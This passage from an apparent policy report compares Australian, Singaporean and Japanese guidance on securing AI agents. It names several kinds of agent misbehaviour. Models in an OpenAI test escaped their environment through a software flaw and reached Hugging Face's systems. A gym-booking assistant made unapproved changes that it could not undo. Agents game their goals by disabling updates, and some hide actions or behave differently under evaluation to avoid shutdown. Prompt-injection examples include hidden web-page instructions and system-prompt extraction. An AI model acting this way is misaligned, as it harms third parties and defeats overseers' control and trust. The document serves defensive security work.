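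One of the agencies' prerequisites is that an organisation should use only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. But the agencies also describe agents' decisions as opaque and say the risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment, so a strict reading would rule out every agent that uses a large language model. An owner can more realistically aim to understand what the model is connected to and the worst it could do with those connections.

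### Threat sharing, evaluations and system-theoretic analysis

The agencies also ask researchers and security teams to fill gaps in knowledge about agents. They want AI developers, governments and industries to share information about attacks and agree on common categories. They say existing frameworks focus on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. That claim was already slightly out of date in May, as OWASP had published its catalogue of threats to agents over a year earlier, and the guide's reading list includes OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications.

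ASD's ACSC and its partners say that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. They say these weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They call for new test data that resembles real deployments and for organisations to share their findings. In the meantime, operators have to use these imperfect tests to decide whether an agent is ready for more access.

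For systems with many interacting parts, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Most security reviews look for weak components. In STPA, the analyst starts with the losses to avoid, draws who or what controls each process, and asks how each control action could lead to a loss. The action "approve a payment" could do so in four ways:

| Problem with the action | Example |
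|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | A supplier stops deliveries because the agent ignored a genuine invoice |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent pays an account that someone changed ten minutes ago |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms delivery |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing approval continues after the contract has ended |

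In all four cases, every component may be working as its developer intended. For example, the agent can pay before delivery even if the payment system and the warehouse database have no flaws. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a late message, and adds a constraint. The payment system could block payment until it receives the warehouse's confirmation. The agencies suggest a security version of the method, STPA-Sec, and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. These methods require a diagram of who controls what, which takes effort to keep accurate if agents can create sub-agents.

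### Is "low-risk" a permanent limit or a place to start?

The guide's strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies add that nobody should ever give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The rule has a practical advantage over any scoring method because it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. If an agent can only summarise public tender notices, an attacker who gains complete control of it can only make it produce a bad summary, whether the organisation's filter stops 90 or 99 per cent of injections. The agencies have little trust in current evaluations, so it is reasonable for them to put limiting the damage first.

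Taken literally, though, the rule excludes most of the agents an office would want. An email assistant reads confidential messages, and even a calendar assistant has access to sensitive entries, such as a finance director's meeting with a bankruptcy lawyer. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping low-value processes instead of giving them to an agent. This is good advice for the tasks the rule still allows, some of which may not be worth automating.

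A permanent limit would also make parts of the guide pointless. ASD's ACSC and its partners explain how to approve high-stakes actions, isolate high-risk agents and issue credentials for privileged work, none of which a low-risk agent should need. They recommend deploying agents in phases and gradually increasing their access, and in their conclusion tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. In a notice on 24 July, ASD (2026) likewise advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), includes both the restriction and the gradual expansion but does not mention the tension between them. In a notice for individuals on 11 August, ASD (2026) repeated only the restriction.

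The agencies probably mean "low-risk" as the limit for now, which an organisation may move beyond as its controls improve. But they don't say what evidence would justify the move, and they consider the evaluations that might provide it unreliable. An organisation could base the decision on the maximum loss instead. Suppose the procurement agent has only drafted orders so far. The company could let it pay existing suppliers up to $200 at a time, with at most ten payments a day. It could then lose at most $2,000 a day until someone notices, and it doesn't need to predict how the model will behave to decide whether it can afford that.

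### Singapore's banking examples under the Australian rule

The Australian rule appears to forbid two of the example systems in Singapore's addendum, Onboarder, which takes on new clients for a financial institution, and ScamSeer, which detects fraud. CSA uses them to demonstrate its method and doesn't urge banks to build them, but it treats their risks as ones an owner can assess and reduce.

The conflict may come partly from how an agent is defined. ASD's ACSC and its partners associate agents with loosely specified goals, autonomous action and long-term plans. Onboarder follows one fixed path, so they might not count it as an agent. ScamSeer is a borderline case because it chooses between paths that its designer has fixed. Either could still do serious harm, even if its steps are predictable.

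A bank could also divide the work and give an agent only the parts that the rule allows:

| Part of the work | Does it fit the Australian rule? |
|---|---|
| Look up public rules on which documents to request | Yes |
| Read the name and address on a passport | No, because the data is sensitive |
| Compare the name with a sanctions list | Ordinary software can do this without an agent |
| Decide whether to open the account | No, because a mistake could do serious harm |

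Dividing the work lowers the risk, but the passport is still sensitive even if staff check every result. A bank that follows the Australian rule literally therefore can't give an agent the job that would save the most time.

CSA considers the risk that remains after controls, while the Australian rule depends on the kind of task. Suppose a bank gives onboarding an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, for a risk of 20. Controls lower the likelihood to 1, which leaves a residual risk of 5. If the bank accepts scores up to 6, it would approve the system. The Australian rule would treat the task the same way whatever the score, because the task still involves passports and decisions about accounts.

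An organisation can follow both approaches if it treats "low-risk" as a starting point. A bank could begin with public documents and use CSA's method to examine each extension. Singapore's approach is better for a fixed process that the bank has tested on thousands of applications, because those tests give it evidence for the likelihood score. The Australian rule is safer for an agent that reads strangers' text and chooses its own steps, because the bank would have little evidence for a likelihood score of 1.

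### Agents that already do mission-critical work

The agencies say at the start of their guide that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026) said something similar when it announced the guide. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, also includes the statement.

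This doesn't strictly contradict the rule. An agent that orders gloves for a power company's repair crews supports a critical service but could do little harm to it. But the agencies also say that defenders must protect national security and critical infrastructure from the specific risks of agents. That would hardly be urgent if agents did only such low-risk work, so some organisations are probably using them for work that the rule excludes.

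The guide offers these organisations little help. Its prerequisites apply before an agent is deployed, and the agencies don't say whether an operator that has already gone further should switch its agents off. The closest advice is to reduce an agent's access and autonomy after failures. An operator could do this before anything fails by letting the agent recommend actions to staff but not carry them out, then restoring its permissions one at a time. Removing an agent suddenly is also risky if the staff who used to do the work have left.

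A National AI Centre survey, cited in Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, found that 43 per cent of Australia's small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI to some extent, but had made little use of agents and other more complex AI. Most of these firms have no existing agent deployments to undo, so they can start with a harmless task.

### AI as a tool for cyber defence

On 27 May 2026, less than four weeks after the guide on agents, ASD published advice on using AI to defend computer systems. New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined ASD in issuing the advice, as did Canada, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. The advice follows the six functions of Australia's security manual: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, AI can sort alerts for analysts, find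 flaws in new code or suggest the order in which to restore systems after an attack.

ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. These criteria are more useful than the term "low-risk", which is undefined. Disconnecting one laptop from the network could meet these criteria, because staff can reconnect it. Wiping a server would not, and neither would the procurement agent's $48,000 payment, since the bank may not be able to recover the money.

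The same publication gives an example that is hard to reconcile with the earlier guide. A red team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to study an organisation's systems, user accounts and known flaws. The model finds that a harmless-looking setting, an excessive permission and a minor software flaw together give an attacker a way in. Such a finding could be very valuable to the defenders, and a model that only analyses data can't break anything itself. But the task is sensitive, because anyone who stole the results would have a list of ways to attack the organisation.

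ASD went further in June, when it added controls to its manual saying that suitable AI models "are used" to help detect incidents and test systems for weaknesses. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* points out that under this wording organisations are expected to use AI, not just consider it, and must work out for themselves what makes a model suitable. The May publication has some questions for vendors that would help, including whether they have measured results from real operations, how they protect the model against prompt injection, and whether the buyer can restrict or disable the AI if circumstances change.

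## How does Japan's guidance cover AI agents?

Japan has no single document on securing AI agents, so a company has to combine advice from the communications and economy ministries, the Japan AI Safety Institute and a group of trainees at IPA.

| Document | Date in 2026 | Main readers | Are agents included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI | 27 March | Developers and providers | No |
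| AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | 31 March | Developers, providers and business users | Yes, mostly as a matter of governance |
| AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide, version 1.20 | 7 July | Developers and providers | Yes, with specific checks |
| Trainees' handbook | 31 July | Companies that adopt AI | Yes |

A developer builds an AI system, a provider turns it into a service, and a business user uses that service at work. In one of the ministries' examples, an airline offers an agent that suggests destinations and books flights. The airline is the provider, and a firm whose staff book business trips through the agent is a business user.

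### Technical guidelines for systems with a fixed plan

The communications ministry's technical guidelines mainly cover large language models and the systems built around them. They focus on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can carry out either just by entering a prompt. They give less space to data poisoning, tampered models and model extraction because these require preparation or persistent access to the model.

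The ministry gives varied examples of prompt injection. An attacker can get a model to reveal its standing instructions by asking it to sort their words by part of speech. A web page can contain a hidden instruction telling any fact-checking AI to declare the page true. In a third example, which is very close to an attack on an agent, the attacker gets the model to generate a database command, and connected software runs it and deletes data.

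The main measure for developers is further training, which teaches a model to follow safety standards and to put its standing instructions above other text. Developers can test the result with public datasets. The ministry mentions an online game, Ailbreak, through which Japan's National Institute of Informatics has collected more than 58,000 records of attacks on language models. About 15 per cent of these attacks (8,911) succeeded. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of real risk, because players may be less skilled or less persistent than criminals.

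Providers have more to do:

- They write restrictions into the standing instructions and keep secrets, such as access keys, out of them.
- They check prompts, outside data and outputs, and block anything suspicious.
- They make the model distinguish the user's prompt from outside data and treat the data with more caution.
- They apply least privilege to the orchestrator, the software that manages the workflow and connects the model to other systems.

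The ministry recommends combining these measures but acknowledges that they cannot eliminate the threats. It also suggests ordinary precautions such as audit logs and limits on request rates. A separate annex describes the measures in more detail.

The guidelines describe an attack that is especially relevant to agents, in which the attacker makes a model call tools repeatedly to run up the provider's bill. A limit on incoming requests doesn't prevent this, because one request can start the loop. If an airline pays ¥2 per flight search and a single message sets off 50,000 searches, the bill is ¥100,000. The airline also needs a limit on tool calls per task.

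The ministry also gives companies a legal reason to follow its advice. Japanese law protects information as a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret by its owner. The ministry believes a company can meet the last condition by using an AI system that has the recommended measures and manages secret data properly, even if the data later leaks.

### The request for advice on MCP

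The ministry excludes agents from its guidelines because the technology is changing too quickly to settle on the threats and measures specific to them. It also warns there that agents and MCP may bring more serious or different kinds of threats, and says it may add to the guidelines later.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took comments on the draft from 26 December 2025 to 29 January 2026. Fourteen of the 52 comments came from organisations and the rest from individuals. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, said in its *Submission of Comments on the MIC's Draft "Guidelines on Technical Measures"* (2026) that its members were considering MCP for practical use in agents and wanted security advice as early as possible. In its full comment, the group complained that the draft read as if the ministry were putting the subject off. The ministry replied that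 it would watch new threats and countermeasures and respond as necessary, but gave no date.

Two technology companies also objected to the exclusion. Cisco said it was contradictory to describe agents as a new threat and then leave them out. It pointed out that the ministry's diagram already had an orchestrator connected to outside systems, so adding a loop that returns results to the orchestrator would be enough to include agents. Palo Alto Networks asked for agents to be a main subject of the next edition, with controls on their identity, tools and communication. Both companies sell security products, but Cisco's point about the diagram is still correct.

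Fujitsu, another technology company, noted that the term "orchestrator" covered some of the ways agents use tools, and proposed a term such as "LLM application" instead. It didn't ask the ministry to include agents. The ministry replied that an orchestrator follows a plan someone has defined in advance, whereas an agent makes its own decisions. The guidelines therefore cover the airline's system if it always searches for flights, shows three of them and waits for the customer to choose. They don't cover it if the model decides whether to search again, check the weather or book. Of Singapore's autonomy levels, the guidelines cover level 1 but not level 3, and level 2 is debatable.

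After the consultation, the ministry added warnings about configuration errors and about attackers who tamper with the documents a chatbot retrieves. It kept the exclusion, for a reason that is only partly convincing. Advice on agents does go out of date quickly, as the July changes to MCP showed, but the ministry took its glossary definition of an agent from OWASP's catalogue of threats to agents, which had been available for more than a year. It could have issued a short provisional annex on permissions and approvals, which are useful whatever protocol an agent uses.

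The government has also started using agents itself. On 20 October 2026, the Digital Agency added them to Gennai, the government's AI service, and planned to roll them out in stages to about 180,000 officials, according to 三村 (2026), in *デジタル庁「源内」にAIエージェント機能、政府職員約18万人へ順次展開*.

Until the ministry fills the gap, an agent's provider can use much of its existing advice. Checking outside data and tightly restricting the orchestrator would help protect the airline's agent. The ministry's two worked examples are less useful, because both are chatbots that only answer questions. For the one that looks up public information in an outside system, the ministry doesn't list permission management among the main measures. This is reasonable for a chatbot that only reads public information, but an airline that copied the list for an agent with a booking tool would leave out one of the agent's most important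 controls.

### Human judgement in the AI Guidelines for Business

Four days after the technical guidelines, the two ministries published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, which does define agents. The law firm Kitahama summarises the changes in *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026). An AI agent is a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously" to achieve a specific goal, even if its autonomy is limited. The ministries use "agentic AI" only for systems in which several agents pursue a goal together, so an airline with only one agent would look for advice under "AI agent".

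The ministries warn that an agent's error can lead to an unwanted order or a deleted file, whereas a chatbot's error would only spread false information. Agents also take in data from more places, which gives attackers more ways in, and they may mistakenly send internal data to outside services. If an agent connects with other AI systems over the internet, the combined system may become uncontrollable.

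Developers, providers and business users have to analyse the risks of each service and choose protection to match. Each of these roles has its own appendix, as does management. For agents, the ministries want companies to rank by importance the decisions that might need human judgement, and choose which ones a person will make. Kitahama stresses that this doesn't mean a person must approve everything. The airline could let its agent search freely and hold a seat for an hour, but require the customer's approval before it takes payment.

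A company that ignores the guidelines may weaken its position in court. Kitahama warns that if a company recognises a serious risk, doesn't require human judgement and then has an accident, this could support a claim for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. It is also not settled whether a customer is bound by the contract if the airline's agent buys a ¥180,000 ticket that the customer never agreed to, so the airline has good reason to record each approval.

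### Checks on prevention, observation and control

The AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide has more detail on what to test. Security is one of its eleven subjects, which also include privacy and fairness. In the July 2026 revision, the institute added checks on agents to six of the ten existing subjects and created an eleventh, "observation and control", for agents alone. It had concluded from published research and interviews with experts that preventive measures couldn't deal with every risk.

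The checks on observation and control fall into three groups. The table's first two columns come from the guide, and the third applies them to the airline.

| Group | What evaluators check | The airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The agent can use only the data and tools it needs | It can book for this customer but cannot open other customers' bookings |
| Prevention | It cannot send out information that must stay private | It cannot put a passport number in a web search |
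| Observation | The system detects unauthorised writing to memory | It notices when a web page tries to save a false preference |
| Observation | Evaluators can see which tools and components ran, and how many agents are active | The log shows that the agent read a hotel page before it changed its search |
| Observation | The system detects high-risk tasks and any drift from the user's goal | It notices that a search for cheap flights has turned into one for business class |
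| Control | A person can step in and stop the agent | Staff can halt a booking before payment |
| Control | The system can interrupt work that uses too many resources | It ends a task after 200 flight searches |

Under the security heading, the institute also asks whether the developer can verify an agent's components, for example with a list of parts and digital signatures, and whether the system can detect that an injection has changed the agent's goal. Its examples of high-risk tasks include automatic trading in goods, signing up for services, deleting files and gaining extra privileges.

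Evaluators check an agent in two ways. In verification, they read the design documents and permission settings to see whether the system meets its requirements. In validation, they run it in an environment close to the real one and see whether it works as intended. The airline might use both like this:

1. An evaluator reads the permission settings and confirms that the booking tool accepts only the current customer's details.
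2. The evaluator gives the agent a budget of ¥80,000 and plants a hidden sentence on a test hotel page saying that the customer has raised it to ¥300,000.
3. The evaluator watches whether the agent starts looking at more expensive flights and whether the system notices the change.
4. If it does, a member of staff tries to stop the booking.

The last step is the most valuable because a stop button is useless if staff can't press it in time. If an alert takes 30 seconds to reach staff and payment takes two seconds, the customer will have paid before staff can intervene. The airline would have to make the software pause before payment, and it might not have discovered this from the design documents.

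However, the institute gives no pass marks for the agent checks. An agent that detects 60 of 100 planted instructions and one that detects 99 could both get a "yes". Evaluators must set their own threshold and should record the score as well as the yes or no answer. The institute refers them to its separate red-teaming guide for detailed advice on simulated attacks.

The institute acknowledges that relying on people to step in is another weakness. Agents can produce more alerts than staff can handle. If the airline's agent makes 20,000 bookings a day and 5 per cent trigger an alert, staff have 1,000 alerts to review. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or more than six people working eight-hour days. Automatic limits on price and destination would leave staff with fewer cases to review.

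The institute also wants evaluators to check whether they can obtain the reasoning text a model generates as it works. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend logging this text, but the institute notes that some people argue against keeping it, for safety reasons. The institute suggests that organisations could encrypt the text and decrypt it only when something goes wrong. This is a sensible compromise for the airline because the text could contain customers' travel plans or health needs.

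### Two scales for classifying an agent

The institute classifies agents on two scales. One is for autonomy:

- An assistive agent follows a person's instructions and has little freedom to choose its actions.
- A semi-autonomous agent handles ordinary tasks by itself but needs approval for high-risk decisions.
- A fully autonomous agent works without continuous supervision, though within goals and limits that people have set.

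The second scale measures the agent's effect on the outside world. At the lowest level it only retrieves information, at the next it can change other digital systems, and at the highest it can directly operate physical equipment. The airline's agent is semi-autonomous if the customer approves each payment, and is at the middle level of the second scale because it changes a booking system.

The airline's agent could be at Singapore's highest autonomy level, because it plans freely, but only semi-autonomous under Japan's guidance. Singapore's scale is more useful for planning tests, since it indicates how many paths a tester might miss. The Japanese scales are easier for a manager to apply, and the second one separates an agent that reads flight times from one that buys tickets. But the institute doesn't sort its checks by these levels, so a company still has to decide which checks a simple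 agent can skip.

### Shutting down part of an agent

When describing evaluation stages, the institute places the evaluation of whole agent systems in the development and provision phases. For the use phase, it lists only LLM systems, although elsewhere it calls for continuous observation of agents. Its work on incident response covers the use phase more directly.

Kazuaki Nimura, a chief researcher at the institute, argues that tests before release cannot fully describe an agent's behaviour, because it also depends on real users, data and tools. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) presents the AI Incident Response System, a framework that adds measures for AI to the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nimura puts the share of prompt injections that get past defences at 1 to 33 per cent. Over ten independent attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding at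 least once would be about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 98 per cent at the higher one. Providers should therefore plan for attacks that succeed.

The framework assesses a system on two qualities:

- Observability is how well the provider can detect an incident and find its source. Ideally, the provider can inspect the inputs and outputs of every component in real time.
- Controllability is how well the provider can contain the damage and recover. Ideally, it can stop only the affected components and have people take over their work.

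Suppose a hotel review service starts sending the airline's agent hostile text that causes strange bookings. Good observability lets the airline trace the bookings to that service within minutes. Good controllability lets it disconnect the service while the agent keeps booking flights and staff answer questions about hotels. Without these capabilities, the airline might have to shut down the whole agent or leave it running while engineers search for the cause.

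Selective shutdown works only if the developer has built the agent from parts that can run separately. It also may not be enough if the damage has already spread. For example, disconnecting the review service won't remove the hostile text if it has reached the agent's memory, so the airline would also have to restore an earlier copy of the memory.

Nimura recommends testing these abilities by recreating real incidents, because repeating the pre-release tests is not enough. The framework focuses on the system's readiness and doesn't describe how to prepare the organisation, so the airline has to decide for itself who can order a shutdown at night. Nimura also proposes common formats for describing AI systems, shared procedures for containing incidents and an early warning network. These would help if the same review service supplied ten airlines, because the first to notice the attack could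 warn the others.

### A handbook by trainees

The other documents give less guidance to companies that buy an agent than to those that build or sell one. The July handbook is written for these buyers, including the staff who choose, manage and secure AI systems. Trainees wrote it, and they state that the views are their own, not IPA's. They limit its validity to two years.

The trainees consider a product's degree of autonomy more important than whether it is generative AI or an agent. They don't draw a firm line between the two because products such as ChatGPT and Gemini now combine both. Judging by autonomy is more practical for a buyer than using the communications ministry's boundary, since a vendor can add a booking tool to a chatbot without changing the product's name.

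The handbook is arranged around seven kinds of harm:

- leaks of information
- actions beyond the permissions granted
- tampering with systems or data
- loss of service
- use of false or poor output
- harm to third parties
- excessive charges

For each kind, the trainees give criteria for rating the risk before controls, then describe possible measures and the risk that remains. A firm whose staff book trips through the airline's agent could start with leaks of travel plans and excessive charges, without first learning the names of the attacks that might cause them. The handbook also covers an AI system from planning and procurement to disposal.

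The trainees recommend giving one executive overall responsibility for AI, with the power to suspend a system or ban an outside service in an emergency. This partly fills the organisational gap in the incident response framework. They also warn that overly strict rules can drive employees to unapproved AI tools, so a ban should come with an alternative. They suggest starting with a minimum set of rules and adding to it, which is realistic for a small firm.

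### Critical sectors and attacks that use AI

It is unclear how much progress the government has made on the AI security guidelines it promised for critical sectors. An August 2026 draft for infrastructure businesses dealt with cyberattacks more generally. The draft followed a series of ransomware attacks and urged businesses to take steps such as buying cyber security insurance, according to The Japan Times' *Japan outlines measures to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks* (2026).

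Other measures from 2026 concern attackers who use AI. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that a draft revision of the national AI plan highlighted this danger in June. In November the government announced an emergency package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). The November measures were worth $63 million and included a team that uses AI to test for vulnerabilities, according to Ofonagoro's *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026).

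### Where the airline would look for advice

For its booking agent, the airline would need most of these documents, and its business customers would need the handbook:

| Question | Document to consult | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| How could a hostile web page mislead the model? | Technical guidelines | Which measures to adapt, since agents are outside the scope |
| Which actions need a person's approval? | AI Guidelines for Business | The price or type of booking that requires it |
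| Do the permissions, alerts and stop button work? | Evaluation guide | What counts as a pass |
| How can staff contain an attack without closing the service? | Incident response framework | Who can order a shutdown |
| Is the agent safe enough for our business trips? | Trainees' handbook | How much risk the firm will accept |

The institute asks whether the agent's access is limited to what it needs, but it doesn't explain how to issue a credential that expires after one booking or how to check a message from a hotel's agent. For those tasks, the airline's developers would do better to use Singapore's controls. They would also have to reconcile differences between the documents. For example, the airline could follow every technical measure from the communications ministry and still have no approval step before payment, because the ministry wrote those measures for systems that don't decide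 to buy anything.

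## What should happen when an agent goes wrong without being attacked?

In two cases in July and August 2026, agents interfered with other organisations' systems as a result of pursuing their own tasks. Australia's signals agency issued a notice about each.

In the first case, OpenAI tested a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark designed to measure their maximum ability in cyber operations. The models looked for the solution outside their test environment. They reached the internet, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI ran internally, and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

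The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed in its 24 July notice that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity, so the test didn't reflect normal use. This is only partly reassuring, because the models got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them. The case also shows a weakness in the usual advice to enforce limits outside the model, since the software that enforces them can have flaws and a capable agent may find one.

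Most of the agency's advice repeated the May guide's recommendations of narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring and a gradual increase in autonomy. The agency also told organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended, and to make sure they can interrupt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

The second case was more ordinary. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day with advice for three groups:

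- Individuals should review and approve what their agents do, especially when an agent deals with other companies' services or may affect other people.
- Online services should expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale.
- Software developers should scan their products for flaws and properly authenticate the people who use them.

### Loopholes, misread requests and deception

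The agency linked the gym case to the behaviour risks that ASD's ACSC and its partners had described in May. One of these is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

Suppose updates take a server offline for ten minutes in a 30-day month. An agent that installs them achieves 99.98 per cent uptime, and one that disables them achieves 100 per cent. The second agent did better by the only measure the company set. The agencies advise developers to include security constraints alongside performance goals, so the company could require every update within seven days. But that rule could have a loophole too, because the agent might install each update and postpone the restart that puts it into effect.

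An agent may also misread a request. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad access to company devices. In their scenario, a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. An honest colleague who only wanted the logs tidied could have got the same result.

The agencies' third concern is deception. An agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, conceal a vulnerability instead of reporting it, or behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation. The agencies refer to actions that people "would interpret as" deceptive, which sensibly avoids the question of what a model intends. Operators can follow the agencies' main recommendation, to compare the agent's reports with independent records, without answering that question. If the agent reports that every update is in place but the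 server's own log shows none since March, something is wrong whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Rogue actions in a security document

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) says its addendum does not specifically address AI safety, but the addendum lists rogue actions, misaligned behaviour and specification gaming. Its term "rogue action" covers harm from errors as well as attacks. CSA also says on its page for the addendum that users need to trust that AI "functions as originally intended", which goes beyond protection from attackers.

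CSA was right to include these risks, because the owner of a wiped database needs to stop the agent and restore the data whatever the cause. The cause matters more afterwards, when the owner tries to prevent a repeat. Blocking a hostile web page stops an injection from recurring, but it doesn't help if the agent misunderstood its instructions.

The focus on attackers does limit CSA's method. If the server agent reads only the company's own instructions and status reports, taint tracing has no untrusted data to follow and won't show that the agent might disable updates. The list of capabilities works better here, because it would include managing systems, and GovTech's framework covers poor performance as well as attacks.

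### Measures that need the model's cooperation

CSA recommends several measures against such failures. The table applies them to the server agent and shows which would still work if the model didn't do what its owner wanted.

| Measure | What the server's owner might do | Does it depend on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the model's documentation | Look for reports that the model exploited loopholes in tests | No, but the developer must have tested for this and reported it |
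| Ask the agent to restate its task | Check that it mentions updates as well as uptime | Yes |
| Self-reflection | Have the agent compare its plan with its instructions | Yes |
| Behavioural tests | Give it an easy way to disable updates on a test server | Partly, as it may behave differently in a test |
| Circuit-breakers | Have software halt it after five changes to settings in an hour | No, if the software runs outside the model |
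| Backups | Restore yesterday's settings | No, if the agent can't alter the backups |
| Human approval | Hold any change to the update service until someone approves it | No, but the approver may rely on the agent's explanation |

Having the agent restate its task takes little effort and can expose a misreading before it does harm. If the agent writes that it will delete the firewall logs, its owner can correct it. Restating is less useful against loopholes, because the agent may restate the task accurately at the start and later discover that disabling updates would improve its result.

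In self-reflection, the model reviews its own plan or output. Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also suggests this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is for organisations that deploy agents. The framework, first published in January and updated to version 1.5 in May, includes the example of Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. A second model checks whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence, and software scores qualities such as relevance. The agent then revises its answer. If the answer doesn't pass both checks within three rounds, the system stops the agent.

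Cyber Sierra's design is stronger than asking a model whether its own work is correct, because it adds a separate judge and a firm limit on attempts. The agent still sometimes used expired documents. The company fixed this without relying on the agent to detect its mistake, by labelling documents with versions and expiry dates so that the system selected only current ones.

A test by Google and three Singapore government agencies shows why a model may miss its own mistakes. Their agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in many cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. An agent reasoning this way could review the form, find nothing wrong and submit it.

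Behavioural tests give the owner evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should, and repeating tests with small variations. Suppose the server agent passes 1,000 independent tests with no harmful actions. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), or up to about six failures a day at 2,000 tasks a day. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use, which is why the agencies' warning about evaluations matters. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend varying the conditions and timing of tests, but a tester can't rule out that the agent can tell when it is being tested.

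Circuit-breakers and backups limit the damage after something goes wrong. If an agent starts deleting one record a second, a circuit-breaker that trips after 20 deletions saves 3,580 of the 3,600 records the agent would have deleted in an hour. It would not stop an agent that makes only one harmful deletion. A sudden stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a server half-updated. The Australian-led guide therefore recommends that agents keep some functions working when others fail, and that operators be able to return to an earlier version known to behave well.

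A nightly backup can restore those 20 records, but restoring them erases any legitimate changes made since the backup. It can't recall an email or a payment. It also covers only the owner's systems, so a company whose agent deletes a supplier's records depends on the supplier having a backup.

### Too many requests for approval

CSA recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Australia and its partners do too, citing system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

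Asking reviewers to approve everything would overwhelm them, as the alerts from the airline's booking agent could. Many requests will also be routine, so reviewers learn to expect nothing wrong, and a more reliable agent can make them less careful. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) described this danger when it launched the IMDA framework. Its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past.

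The agencies' answer is to automate low-risk decisions and save people's attention for the rest. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. It then divided the requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
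|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the person who asked has confirmed |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent, once an engineer has approved its proposed fix |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | People only |

With 1,000 requests, engineers would review 300 proposals instead of 900. At four minutes each, that takes 20 hours instead of 60. A reviewer also audits a sample of the first tier every two weeks.

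The saving depends on putting each request in the right tier. Dayos puts access requests in the first tier and treats them as fully reversible, which is doubtful. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by the next audit the employee may have read or copied the files. The employee's confirmation is no protection either, since the employee asked for the access. Requests for access to a shared calendar could stay in the first tier, but requests for access to payroll records belong in the second.

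Tencent, the Chinese technology company, varies how long approvals last in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps reviewers who can't read them. These explanations can be wrong, though, and IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acted. For risky commands, reviewers should see the exact change as well as the explanation.

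IMDA recommends checking the reviewers too. An organisation can track how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without checking, or that the agent is good. Response times help to tell which, because someone who approves a firewall change in three seconds hasn't checked it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject.

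IMDA advises that the software refuse an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or if no approval rule exists for a new kind of action. This may delay legitimate work overnight, but without this default an agent could get around a reviewer by acting after hours.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

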